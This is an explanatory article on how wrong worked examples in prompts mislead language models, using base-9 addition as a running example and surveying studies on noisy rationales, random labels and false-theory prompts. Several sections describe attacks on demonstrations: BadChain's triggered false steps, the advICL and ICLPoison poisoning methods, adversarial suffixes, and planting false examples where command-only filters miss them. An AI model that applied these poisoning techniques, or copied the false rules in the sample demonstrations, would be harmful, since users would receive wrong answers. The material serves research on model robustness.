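# Flawed examples in prompts and how they mislead the reasoning of language models

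## Worked examples in prompts and what a model takes from them

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. People who want a model to do a particular task often put worked examples in the prompt. Developers write these examples by hand or use software to pick them from a collection. Each worked example, or demonstration, consists of a question, usually some reasoning, and an answer. The query, which is the new question the model has to answer, follows the last demonstration.

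Some demonstrations are wrong, either by mistake or because someone wanted the model to fail. A model that follows a wrong demonstration can fail on a query that it would have answered correctly without demonstrations. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, and the dispute is largely about what a model takes from a demonstration.

### One stretch of text

A model receives the instruction, the examples and the query as a single sequence of tokens. Chat products add markers that show who wrote each part, but those markers are tokens in the same sequence.

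*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses a prompt that lists a dozen short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. Complaints are labeled "bar" and pleasant experiences are labeled "foo". The last line is a new complaint followed by an arrow but no label, and the model writes "bar". It cannot have learned that pairing in training, because the pairing exists only in this prompt. This ability is called in-context learning. The model uses the examples in its prompt to work out what to do, and its weights (the numbers set during training) don't change.

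Gao and Gao traced how three open models of three to four billion parameters do this. The token for each label comes to hold both the label and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, write the class there. When the model reaches the final arrow, about ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels stored with the matching class. This lookup does not check whether a stored pairing is correct. When the labels are ordinary words, the influence of their usual meanings comes from outside this circuit.

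### Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 and is the source of the standard vocabulary for prompts with and without demonstrations. Until then, developers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights through further training on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues put the task into the prompt instead. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, which for GPT-3 meant roughly 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

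Brown and colleagues pointed out that zero-shot prompts can be unfairly hard even for people. Someone who hears only "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" does not know which columns to include, and one sample table would show them. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it saw in training. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning originally emerged at around 100 billion parameters, and the threshold has been falling since. Gao and Gao found their circuit in a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

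Demonstrations that gave only a question and its answer did little to help models with problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the steps to each demonstration. In its best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A plain demonstration gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought demonstration first works out that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the plain demonstration, but after the worked one it wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

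Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out reasoning steps helps. They had models write a row of dots before the answer, which allowed extra computation without any reasoning content, and scores were about the same as with plain prompting. Scores were also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer. To help, the steps evidently have to come before the answer, so that the model can use them to compute it.

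Demonstrations are one way to get such steps, and an instruction is another. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, appended "Let's think step by step" to the question and gave no examples at all. On two sets of school arithmetic problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K, an OpenAI model of that period (text-davinci-002) gave these percentages of correct answers:

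| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot, 8 plain demonstrations | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot, 8 chain-of-thought demonstrations | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Most of the gain came from writing out steps, and the demonstrations added a smaller amount. Newer models readily write steps without being shown how, and Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that strong ones may largely ignore the content of demonstrations in mathematics.

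### Reasoning models, refusal training and safety filters

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write long reasoning before it answers. It usually learns this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a kind of training by reward that makes outputs that reach the right answer more likely. The effect of reasoning on arithmetic is large. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with its reasoning set to maximum and 14.2% with it set to minimum.

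Developers also train models to decline certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. This refusal training uses both harmful and harmless requests, and favours refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest usefully. The resulting tendency is stored in the model's weights.

A safety filter is a separate check on a model's inputs or outputs. It looks for prohibited content, or for instructions from an untrusted source, such as a web page the model is reading for a user. If it finds any, the system can block the text before it reaches the model or the user.

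### A running example in base 9

A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt has a simple form:

[x₁, T₁, y₁, …, xₙ, Tₙ, yₙ, x_query]

The prompt contains n demonstrations and a query, x_query. The first demonstration consists of a question x₁, its rationale T₁ (the reasoning steps) and its answer y₁. Plain few-shot prompting leaves out the rationales, and zero-shot prompting leaves only x_query. Any of these prompts may begin with an instruction.

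The notation and the example below, addition in base 9, follow *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024). Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right, so a column that adds up to nine or more carries.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| x₁ | In base 9, what is 86 + 57? |
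| T₁ | Right column: 6 + 7 is thirteen, which is one nine and 4 over. Write 4, carry 1. Left column: 8 + 5 + 1 is fourteen, which is one nine and 5 over. Write 5, carry 1. The carried 1 goes in front. |
| y₁ | 154 |
| x_query | In base 9, what is 62 + 58? |

The correct answer to the query is 131. In the right column, 2 + 8 is ten, which is one nine and 1 over, so the digit is 1 and 1 is carried. In the left column, 6 + 5 + 1 is twelve, which is one nine and 3 over, so the digit is 3 and the last carry goes in front. Converting to decimal confirms both sums: 78 + 52 = 130, which is 154 in base 9, and 56 + 53 = 109, which is 131 in base 9.

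The task suits the subject because the wrong rule is easy to apply by mistake. Anyone who forgets the base and adds in decimal gets 143 for the demonstration and 120 for the query, and both answers look plausible. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 to test how much models depended on the conditions most common in their training text. GPT-4 did much worse in these bases than in base 10. Providing up to 16 worked demonstrations narrowed the gap, but in base 9 it remained substantial, and the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth.

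Those results are old. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every one of a set of number puzzles, whatever the base. Reasoning models can also cross-check such sums. Sample responses in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) add 66 and 50 in base 7 by columns and also by converting to decimal and back, and get 146 both ways. Small models are still unreliable. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters the carry rule for base 7 but no demonstrations. It got 8% of three-digit additions right at the first attempt, but for 98% of them it produced a right answer at least once in 32 attempts. A model that can do the sums, but not dependably, has the most to gain from a good demonstration.

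### Four things a demonstration can convey

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated four kinds of information in a demonstration: the format, the range of possible answers, the kind of input, and the rule linking inputs to answers. In the base-9 prompt, the format is a few lines of column arithmetic followed by a bare number. The possible answers are numerals with no digit above 8, the input is a two-digit sum, and the rule is addition with a carry at nine.

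Format is the easiest thing for a model to pick up from worked examples. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) describes tests on models that take in audio as well as text. One of them, BLSP-Emo, followed the required output format in 66.8% of cases with no demonstration and in 98.0% with one. Adding demonstrations hardly changed performance on the tasks themselves, so a model can learn the form of an answer without learning anything about how to find it.

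The range of answers shown in a prompt can strongly affect a model's own answers. When Min and colleagues replaced the labels in their demonstrations with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used a task whose correct answer was "dog", with eight demonstrations that had nonsense labels from a list of five, such as "vex" and "orb". The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". These were base models of at most eight billion parameters, not trained as assistants. In one assistant model, the usual chat markers considerably weakened a related effect.

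The kind of question used in the demonstrations matters too. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstration inputs with unrelated sentences, scores dropped by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. The choice of inputs can make even correct demonstrations misleading. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) took film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative", edited some so that a negation reversed their meaning ("can't say" for "can say"), and corrected the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary reviews still fell, in some cases below the zero-shot level. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of reversals leads the model to apply a reversal where none belongs.

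In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways a model can get the rule. In task recognition, the demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows from training. In task learning, the model learns a new pairing of inputs and answers from the demonstrations. They found that task recognition did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while task learning improved with both. The foo-and-bar prompt requires task learning. Base-9 addition probably requires recognition in a strong model and some learning in a weak one.

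Recognition has a standard mathematical description, in which the model weighs up possible tasks. The words "Albert Einstein was" could lead to "German" or to "a physicist". In the example from *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier lines that pair Tesla, Newton and Curie with their occupations settle which is meant. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, write the probability of a prompt under a task t as a product, with one factor for each part. Combined with a prior probability P(t) for each task, and without the rationales, this gives

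P(t | prompt) ∝ P(t) · P(instruction | t) · P(x₁, y₁ | t) · … · P(xₙ, yₙ | t) · P(x_query | t)

Each demonstration multiplies the odds between two candidate tasks. If a demonstration ending in 154 is a hundred times as probable under "add in base 9" as under "add in decimal", three such demonstrations shift the odds by a factor of a million. Tong and colleagues prove that, for a task that appeared in the model's training, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, down to a floor that depends on how far the real model departs from this ideal. Demonstrations can even override the usual reading of an oddly worded instruction. If a user of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply", enough examples of replies can correct a model whose training data contained the word mostly in code, where it means "undo".

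Liu argues that the nonsense-label result is evidence against this account, because such a reasoner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. The objection is weaker than it looks, since "answer with one of these five words" is itself a possible task, and the demonstrations support it rather well.

The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the intended task. Suppose the base-9 demonstration ends in 143. The format is right, the problem is still a two-digit sum, and 143 is a valid base-9 numeral, but the rule is wrong. The same multiplication now favours decimal addition, and only the words "in base 9" count against it. The error doesn't affect a model that takes only the format, range and kind of question from this demonstration, but a model that also takes the rule answers 120.

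Gao and Gao measured a small version of this by replacing the sentence in one demonstration with one of the opposite class and keeping its label, so that "foo" now followed a complaint. In prompts with six demonstrations, this divided the odds of the right label by about 18, while substituting a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference. A measurement on Llama-3.2-3B gave a factor of only about 1.3, so the effect of a single false pairing varies widely even among models of similar size.

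## The ways a worked example can be wrong

A demonstration that gives 143 as the sum of 86 and 57 contains no error in decimal arithmetic. It is wrong only because the question asks for base 9. Whether an example is wrong therefore depends on the task. Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function of an input and a set of conditions, such as the number base. With the conditions fixed, Qiu and colleagues write g for that function, and a demonstration with question x and answer y is correct if

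y = g(x)

A worked example should give the correct answer, which for 86 + 57 in base 9 is 154. If it includes a rationale, each step should also be true and help to reach the answer. A flawed example fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

Some prompts never name the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. In one task from *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026), the model has to work out which arithmetic operation a set of examples follows. An example here is wrong only if it breaks the rule that most of the others follow. Jiao and colleagues change one example to follow a different rule, and only when the unchanged examples clearly outnumber it. If seven examples use addition and one uses multiplication, the multiplication is the error, but if four use each, there is no right answer.

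### Flaws in the base-9 example

The same sum can go wrong in several ways, and they differ in what a model could copy from them.

| Flaw | Reasoning shown for 86 + 57 | Answer shown | Answer to 62 + 58 from a model that copies the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no reasoning | None | 152 | Wrong, but not predictable |
| Useless step | The correct steps, plus a remark about oceans | 154 | 131, with a stray remark |
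| False step, correct answer | The correct steps, plus "13 + 8 = 21" | 154 | 131, or wrong in some unpredictable way |
| Wrong rule | 6 + 7 is 13, write 3, carry 1. 8 + 5 + 1 is 14, write 14. | 143 | 120 |
| Triggered false step | The correct steps, unless the question contains a certain phrase | 154, or a wrong number if the phrase is there | 131, or wrong if the phrase is there |

A bare wrong answer such as 152 teaches a model very little, because it doesn't include the steps that led to it. If the model then gets 62 + 58 wrong, we can't tell from its answer whether the example caused the mistake.

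Zhou and colleagues studied bad steps inserted into rationales that still end in the correct answer. They distinguished irrelevant steps, which are true but have no bearing on the problem, from inaccurate steps, which concern the problem but are false. In one of their base-9 rationales, a step that gives the digit 5 is followed by the statement that Earth has five oceans. All the original steps remain, so the solution is still valid if the inserted steps are skipped. An inserted step can be hard to classify. "13 + 8 = 21", which they added to the rationale for 86 + 57, is false in base 9, where the sum is 22. But the line before it is explicitly in decimal, and in decimal the step is true but irrelevant.

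Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, removed the valid steps as well. In one of their problems, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten rationale computes that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39 as well, so someone who checked only the final answer would accept it.

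A triggered flaw needs several demonstrations. In some, the question contains an unusual phrase and the rationale includes an extra false step that changes the answer. The other demonstrations are correct. Together they show a conditional rule, such as adding in base 9 unless the phrase appears. Tests with queries that lack the phrase would not reveal the flaw. An attack called BadChain works this way.

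### Telling copying from random error

A consistent wrong rule is the most informative flaw for research because it predicts a specific wrong answer, which for decimal addition is 120. A model that answers 120 may have copied the rule, while one that answers 127 has made some other mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses similar texts, with base-10 working presented as base 9, to test whether a model that grades answers prefers the genuine base-9 solution.

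One weakness of the base-9 example as a test of copying is that a model might answer 120 with no demonstration at all. Wu and colleagues found that models tend to fall back on decimal addition when a task departs from the usual conditions. Copying should therefore be measured by how much more often 120 appears with the flawed demonstration than without it. It also helps to know that the model understands the question. Wu and colleagues checked this separately by asking which integer follows a given one in the base concerned, which shows whether the model carries at the right digit. A less familiar wrong rule would give a cleaner test. Forgetting to add the carry to the left column gives 144 for the demonstration and 121 for the query, and 121 is probably a rarer mistake than 120.

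In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built FakeContext-Bench, a test with 3,500 items based on 700 false theories in subjects from physics to history. In one item, a user presents a home-made law of mechanics, in which force is mass times final velocity divided by time, and three worked examples that follow it consistently. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The home-made law gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8 newtons because real physics uses the change in velocity.

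The real answer and the false theory's answer are both known in advance, so each response can be classified as one, the other or neither. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer in 49.6% of items, the false theory's answer in 40.4% and something else in 10.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the real answer in only 12.9% and the false theory's answer in 81.9%. For each of the six 2026 models in the test, at least four in five wrong answers matched the false theory's prediction, which is strong evidence that the models were following the theory's rule rather than making random errors.

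The prompts also contain the user's claim to have checked the law, so the examples might not be causing the errors. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 base models. Their main score is the percentage of answers that match reality, out of all those that match either reality or the false theory. Removing the user's claim raised this score by 7.5 points on average, and removing the examples raised it by 29.8. Most of the effect therefore came from the examples, at least in these models, which had not been trained as assistants.

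### Four things that are not flawed examples

Several other things can lead a model to answer 120, and they are easy to confuse with a flawed demonstration.

The query itself can contain distracting facts. Zhou and colleagues give a version of 62 + 58 that also mentions two base-10 sums, 6 + 6 = 12 and 3 + 7 = 10, neither of which helps. In this case the demonstrations may be sound, but the model has to ignore part of the question.

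A user can also suggest an answer, for instance by adding "I think it's 120". A model that agrees despite its own evidence shows sycophancy, a tendency to adopt the user's view. The suggestion applies only to that query, whereas a false rule carries over to new ones. If the query changes to 44 + 38 in base 9, the suggestion of 120 no longer applies, but a model that has picked up decimal addition from an example will answer 82 instead of 83.

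A corrupted partial solution is an unfinished answer to the query that already contains an error. The prompt might contain "2 + 8 is 10, write 0, carry 1" for the model to finish. The error is already part of the model's own answer, so the model doesn't have to transfer it from another problem. Liu and colleagues describe the same risk in systems that save intermediate results, where a wrong result that passes a check can carry its error into later steps.

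A flawed demonstration contains only a solved problem, whereas an injected instruction is a command, such as "answer every sum in decimal". An attacker can still deliver a false example by the same route as prompt injection, by planting it in a document that a model will read. A check that looks only for commands would miss it.

### True examples with altered wording

Some of the best-known attacks on demonstrations use software to search for small changes in wording that push a model towards a wrong answer. They keep the original labels and do not make the examples false.

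Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, introduced an early attack of this kind, called advICL. It changes letters and words in the demonstrations, while limiting how far each sentence drifts from the original, and leaves the query unchanged. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong under attack. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, the rate was 59% with one demonstration and 98% with eight. A version that worked on queries the attacker had not seen reached 72% on the same task. Human annotators judged 88 to 96% of the altered examples acceptable in coherence, grammar and fluency.

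Small changes of wording also lowered the accuracy of a much stronger model, GPT-4, by 10%. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents the attack, ICLPoison, which swaps words for synonyms, replaces single characters or adds a few tokens at the end. The attacker doesn't know the query or which model will read the examples.

Short odd endings can be more effective than misspellings. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) add such an ending, called an adversarial suffix, to each demonstration. The attack needs no trigger phrase in the query, but the attacker needs full access to the model to find the suffix. With eight altered demonstrations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model called every film review positive, so its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 81% to zero. In the same test,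 an attack modelled on advICL left accuracy on negative reviews at 86% and lowered accuracy on positive ones from 97% to 84%.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models are old or small. Qiu and colleagues provide newer evidence from tests with negated film reviews. With 32 demonstrations, all negated, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98% to 66%, while that of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed. But Qiu and colleagues did not tune their edits against each model, so this doesn't show that the large models would withstand edits found by search.

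Such attacks are treated separately because the example stays true to a human reader. A film review with a misspelt word and the label "positive" is still a positive review, so y = g(x) holds. The harm comes from how a particular model processes a particular string. The remedies therefore differ. Someone who knows base 9 can find and correct the error in 143, but a true example has no such error to correct. Rewording should also remove a carefully chosen misspelling but leave a false rule intact. Qiu and colleagues point out that some earlier studies changed the meaning of an example and kept the old label, which makes it an ordinary flawed demonstration.

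### Hard cases

If a teacher writes ten base-9 examples and accidentally puts 155 instead of 154 in one of them, that example is flawed. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adapts a list of student errors that separates slips (isolated errors in otherwise correct work) from misconceptions (which come from a faulty understanding of the subject) and from the choice of a wrong procedure. A slip like the teacher's damages one example, but a misconception or a wrong procedure tends to recur in every example the person writes, which gives a model a consistent rule to copy. A single demonstration that ends in 143 could contain a slip or one of these recurring errors, and it takes a second demonstration to tell which.

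An example may also contain a mistake and label it as one, as in "a common error is 143, but the correct answer is 154". This example isn't flawed, since everything it asserts is true, though the wrong number may still influence a model. It can become flawed later if a program copies only the question and the first number after it into a new prompt, which removes the warning and leaves 143 as the answer.

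A correct example can still mislead a model if it comes from an unusual part of the task. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both base 9 and decimal. If a prompt contains only sums in which no column reaches nine, every example is correct, but only the words "base 9" show that the model should not add in decimal. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes the same problem in abstract puzzles, where models produced rules that fitted the examples but were not the intended ones.

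Qiu and colleagues deal with such cases by separating correctness from utility. The utility of a demonstration is the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a correct demonstration has negative utility if it raises the error rate. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) gives an instance. In one of its five comparisons, accuracy fell from 88% zero-shot to 73% with ten plain question-and-answer examples. Full derivations for a related task raised it only to 78%, while derivations for the same task raised it to 99.7%. In another comparison, the ten plain examples raised accuracy from 55% to 69%. Utility is a poor definition of a flaw because it depends on the model, the query and the other examples in the prompt, so the same example could count as flawed for one model and sound for another.

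In the last case, the user wants the model to follow an invented rule. A company may number its parts in its own way, or a game may redefine addition. The demonstrations then define g, and a model that "corrects" them to ordinary arithmetic is wrong. Li and colleagues allow for this in a separate test, where they state in the prompt that the unusual rule applies to the query and count the rule's answer as correct. Their main benchmark is less clear-cut. In the mechanics item, the user believes in the home-made law and might well want 24 as the answer. The only signs that 8 is right are that the question asks for the "actual" force and that the law is described as a personal theory. Some answers that the benchmark counts as errors may therefore be reasonable interpretations of the user's request.

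### Whether intent matters

The term "flawed demonstration" covers examples that are wrong by accident as well as those made wrong on purpose. Planted examples are worse on average than honest mistakes because an attacker can choose the most damaging error and repeat it.

But that difference is visible in the examples, in how many are wrong and whether they share a rule. A model receives the same tokens whoever wrote them, so 143 has the same effect whether a tired teacher or a saboteur wrote it. Some flaws have no human author. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) concerns demonstrations that models write for themselves, whose rationales may justify an answer after the fact instead of leading to it. Such unreliable rationales misled the models that used them, although nobody intended to deceive them.

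Intent is better left out of the definition of a flawed example, but it matters when deciding what to do about one. An honest mistake only needs to be corrected, while an example that someone planted deliberately is a reason to check all the others in the collection.

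## Whether the correctness of examples matters

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups filled prompts with wrong examples and found that accuracy hardly changed. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that a few false steps could erase the entire accuracy gain from worked examples. These findings are compatible because the models needed the examples much more for some tasks than for others.

### Random labels and illogical reasoning

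The best-known evidence that correctness matters little comes from Min and colleagues. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. A typical task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The prompts normally had 16 plain demonstrations. The researchers compared prompts with only correct labels to prompts with labels drawn at random from the possible ones. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

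Random labels are a weaker test than they seem, because when there are only two labels, a random draw is right about half the time, so the prompt as a whole doesn't demonstrate a false rule. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in learning from demonstrations, kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice. Its classification score fell by nearly 10% but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

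Wang and colleagues asked the same question about reasoning. They rewrote the rationale in every demonstration like the one in the chocolate problem, where the steps make no sense but still end in 39. Their main model was text-davinci-002, which Kojima and colleagues had also used, and they tested it on GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of questions whose answers combine several facts. They scored Bamboogle answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer.

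| Demonstrations | GSM8K (% correct) | Bamboogle (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Correct reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Examples with invalid reasoning kept 81% of the score that correct reasoning achieved on GSM8K and 87% on Bamboogle, which is where the often-quoted figure of "80–90%" comes from. But these percentages include the part of the score that models already reached with examples that had no reasoning. Invalid reasoning kept about three quarters of the improvement that correct reasoning brought over that baseline on both tests.

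The model mostly didn't imitate the invalid logic. When it reached a right answer, its own steps were almost always valid. Unrelated reasoning did far more damage. With demonstrations such as a rationale about someone's haircut for the chocolate problem, accuracy on GSM8K fell below the level for demonstrations without reasoning. In 15 of 20 responses that Wang and colleagues read, the model copied this flaw and wrote about something unrelated to its question.

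Critics objected that these tests covered only a few easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three demonstrations per task with nonsensical reasoning and a correct answer. In one, the reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, did almost as well on average with these demonstrations as with valid reasoning, and better than with answers alone. Schaeffer and colleagues had the resources to test only one model. They also found errors in the published prompts for three of the tasks. In one prompt, −41 changed to −61 halfway through a multiplication, but the final answer was still the correct 123.

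GPT-4 gave a similar result on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave the model one worked example and a new word to decode. In one version, they replaced the letters in the worked steps with random ones. In another, the prompt described a shift of 13 places but the example used a shift of 14. Accuracy stayed about the same in both versions.

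The mismatched version is the more surprising of the two because its error is consistent and its answer is also wrong. The example decodes "ghom" as "stay", but a shift of 13 gives "tubz". But GPT-4 had other sources for the right rule, since the prompt stated it and a shift of 13 is by far the most common one in internet text.

### False steps in base-9 addition

Zhou and colleagues built NoRa (short for "noisy rationales"), a collection of 26,391 questions, to measure the effect of bad steps in demonstrations whose final answers are correct. The questions cover addition in base 9 and base 11, translating commands into sequences of symbols, and family relations, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is.

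The researchers mainly used GPT-3.5, with three demonstrations per prompt. Each base-9 rationale had eight correct steps, and the researchers inserted more steps among them. Without demonstrations, the model got 7.2% of the sums right.

| Steps inserted per rationale | Irrelevant steps (% correct) | False steps (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 23.2 |
| 4 | 30.3 | 10.1 |
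| 6 | 26.6 | 6.0 |

With six false steps per rationale, the demonstrations were slightly worse than none, even though each still contained a complete correct solution and a correct answer. Increasing the number of these demonstrations from one to five lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 5.7%, whereas the same increase in clean demonstrations raised it from 24.8% to 50.5%.

Random variation in the model's output doesn't explain the drop. When Zhou and colleagues made GPT-3.5 always choose the most probable next token, accuracy with clean demonstrations rose to 61.0%, but with six false steps it stayed at 5.0%. Google's Gemini Pro (January 2024 version) had the same weakness. It was much better at the task but lost even more accuracy, falling from 88.0% with clean rationales to about 21% with four false steps in each.

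All these models, including those in the studies that found little effect, are several generations old. Their exact scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the difference between the results still needs an explanation.

### Comparisons that isolate the error

A wrong example can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the error. Researchers can attribute the drop to the error only by comparing the flawed prompt with several others.

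We can measure the loss from flawed demonstrations against a prompt that contains the same demonstrations in their correct form. Comparing with a zero-shot prompt shows whether the flawed demonstrations did active harm or simply stopped helping. Comparing with a prompt that contains irrelevant text of the same length shows how much of the loss comes from having extra text in the prompt.

NoRa includes all of these comparisons for base-9 addition. With six false steps inserted, GPT-3.5 lost 40.4 points. With six irrelevant steps, it lost 19.8, so only the remaining 20.6 can be attributed to falsehood. With two inserted steps, falsehood accounted for 16.1 of the 23.2 points lost. The two kinds of steps differ in length, since a remark about the world's oceans is longer than "5 + 9 = 14". If length itself hurts performance, these figures understate the share of the loss due to falsehood.

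The apparent benefit of invalid examples depends on the baseline. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, demonstrations with invalid reasoning scored 39.5%, a large improvement on the 15.4% for demonstrations with no reasoning. But Kojima and colleagues had got 40.7% with no examples, just by adding "Let's think step by step". The two set-ups seem comparable, since correct worked examples scored 48.7% in Kojima and colleagues' tests and 48.5% in Wang and colleagues'.

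Measured this way, correct examples scored about eight points higher than the instruction, and invalid ones scored no higher. The experiment shows that invalid examples can prompt a model to reason in steps as well as a short instruction does, but correctness may still matter for whatever else examples contribute.

The last comparison checks the format of the answers. A program usually scores them, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if it reads the wrong part of the response. Cheng and colleagues found this fault in widely used software for GSM8K, which took the last number in a response as the answer. Models given no examples often put their answer in a box, as the prompt had asked. After the researchers changed the program to read the box, zero-shot scores rose above few-shot scores. The examples had mainly been teaching the models to write answers in a form the program could read.

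The same fault could distort a study of flawed examples. If an altered demonstration changes how a model presents its answer, the score falls even when the reasoning is sound. Min and colleagues avoided this by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, so no answer could have the wrong form. Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether Codex produced an answer under every kind of prompt, and it did on almost all tasks. The problem did arise in NoRa's command-translation tasks. When GPT-3.5 always chose the most probable token, up to 30% of its responses ran past the length limit, which is a different failure from bad reasoning.

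### Scrambled examples and correct ones that do harm

Newer models need worked examples less, at least for school mathematics. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters worked examples in which they had replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX". In most cases accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The prompts still contained an instruction to reason step by step.

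Correct demonstrations did clearly improve the reasoning of some smaller or older models, namely Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion, from 2023. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion are both smaller than that Llama 2 model but did best with no demonstrations, so training seems to matter as well as size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that they no longer need examples of it.

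The experiment shows that these models could do without the examples, but neither a row of X's nor a shuffled solution contains a rule that a model could copy. A clear and coherent false example might still mislead these models. The false scientific theories that Li and colleagues put into prompts are closer to that case, and they often misled much stronger models.

Examples can also do harm without containing anything false, as Qiu and colleagues showed with negated film reviews. When they replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" as a control, accuracy dropped only mildly. The negated reviews evidently did something more specific than clutter the prompt or obscure the task.

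The position of the negated examples also mattered. When 28 of the 32 examples were negated, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 58.1% if the negated examples were the ones nearest the query and 72.9% if they were placed at random.

Qiu and colleagues found a smaller effect in logic puzzles, where they added distracting facts to the examples and reordered the premises but left the solutions intact. On the hard puzzles, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 57.8% with clean examples and 51.9% with cluttered ones, slightly below its 53.0% with no examples. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, released in 2026, fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), correct examples can also mislead reasoning models, which may copy steps from an example that resembles the query but calls for a different method.

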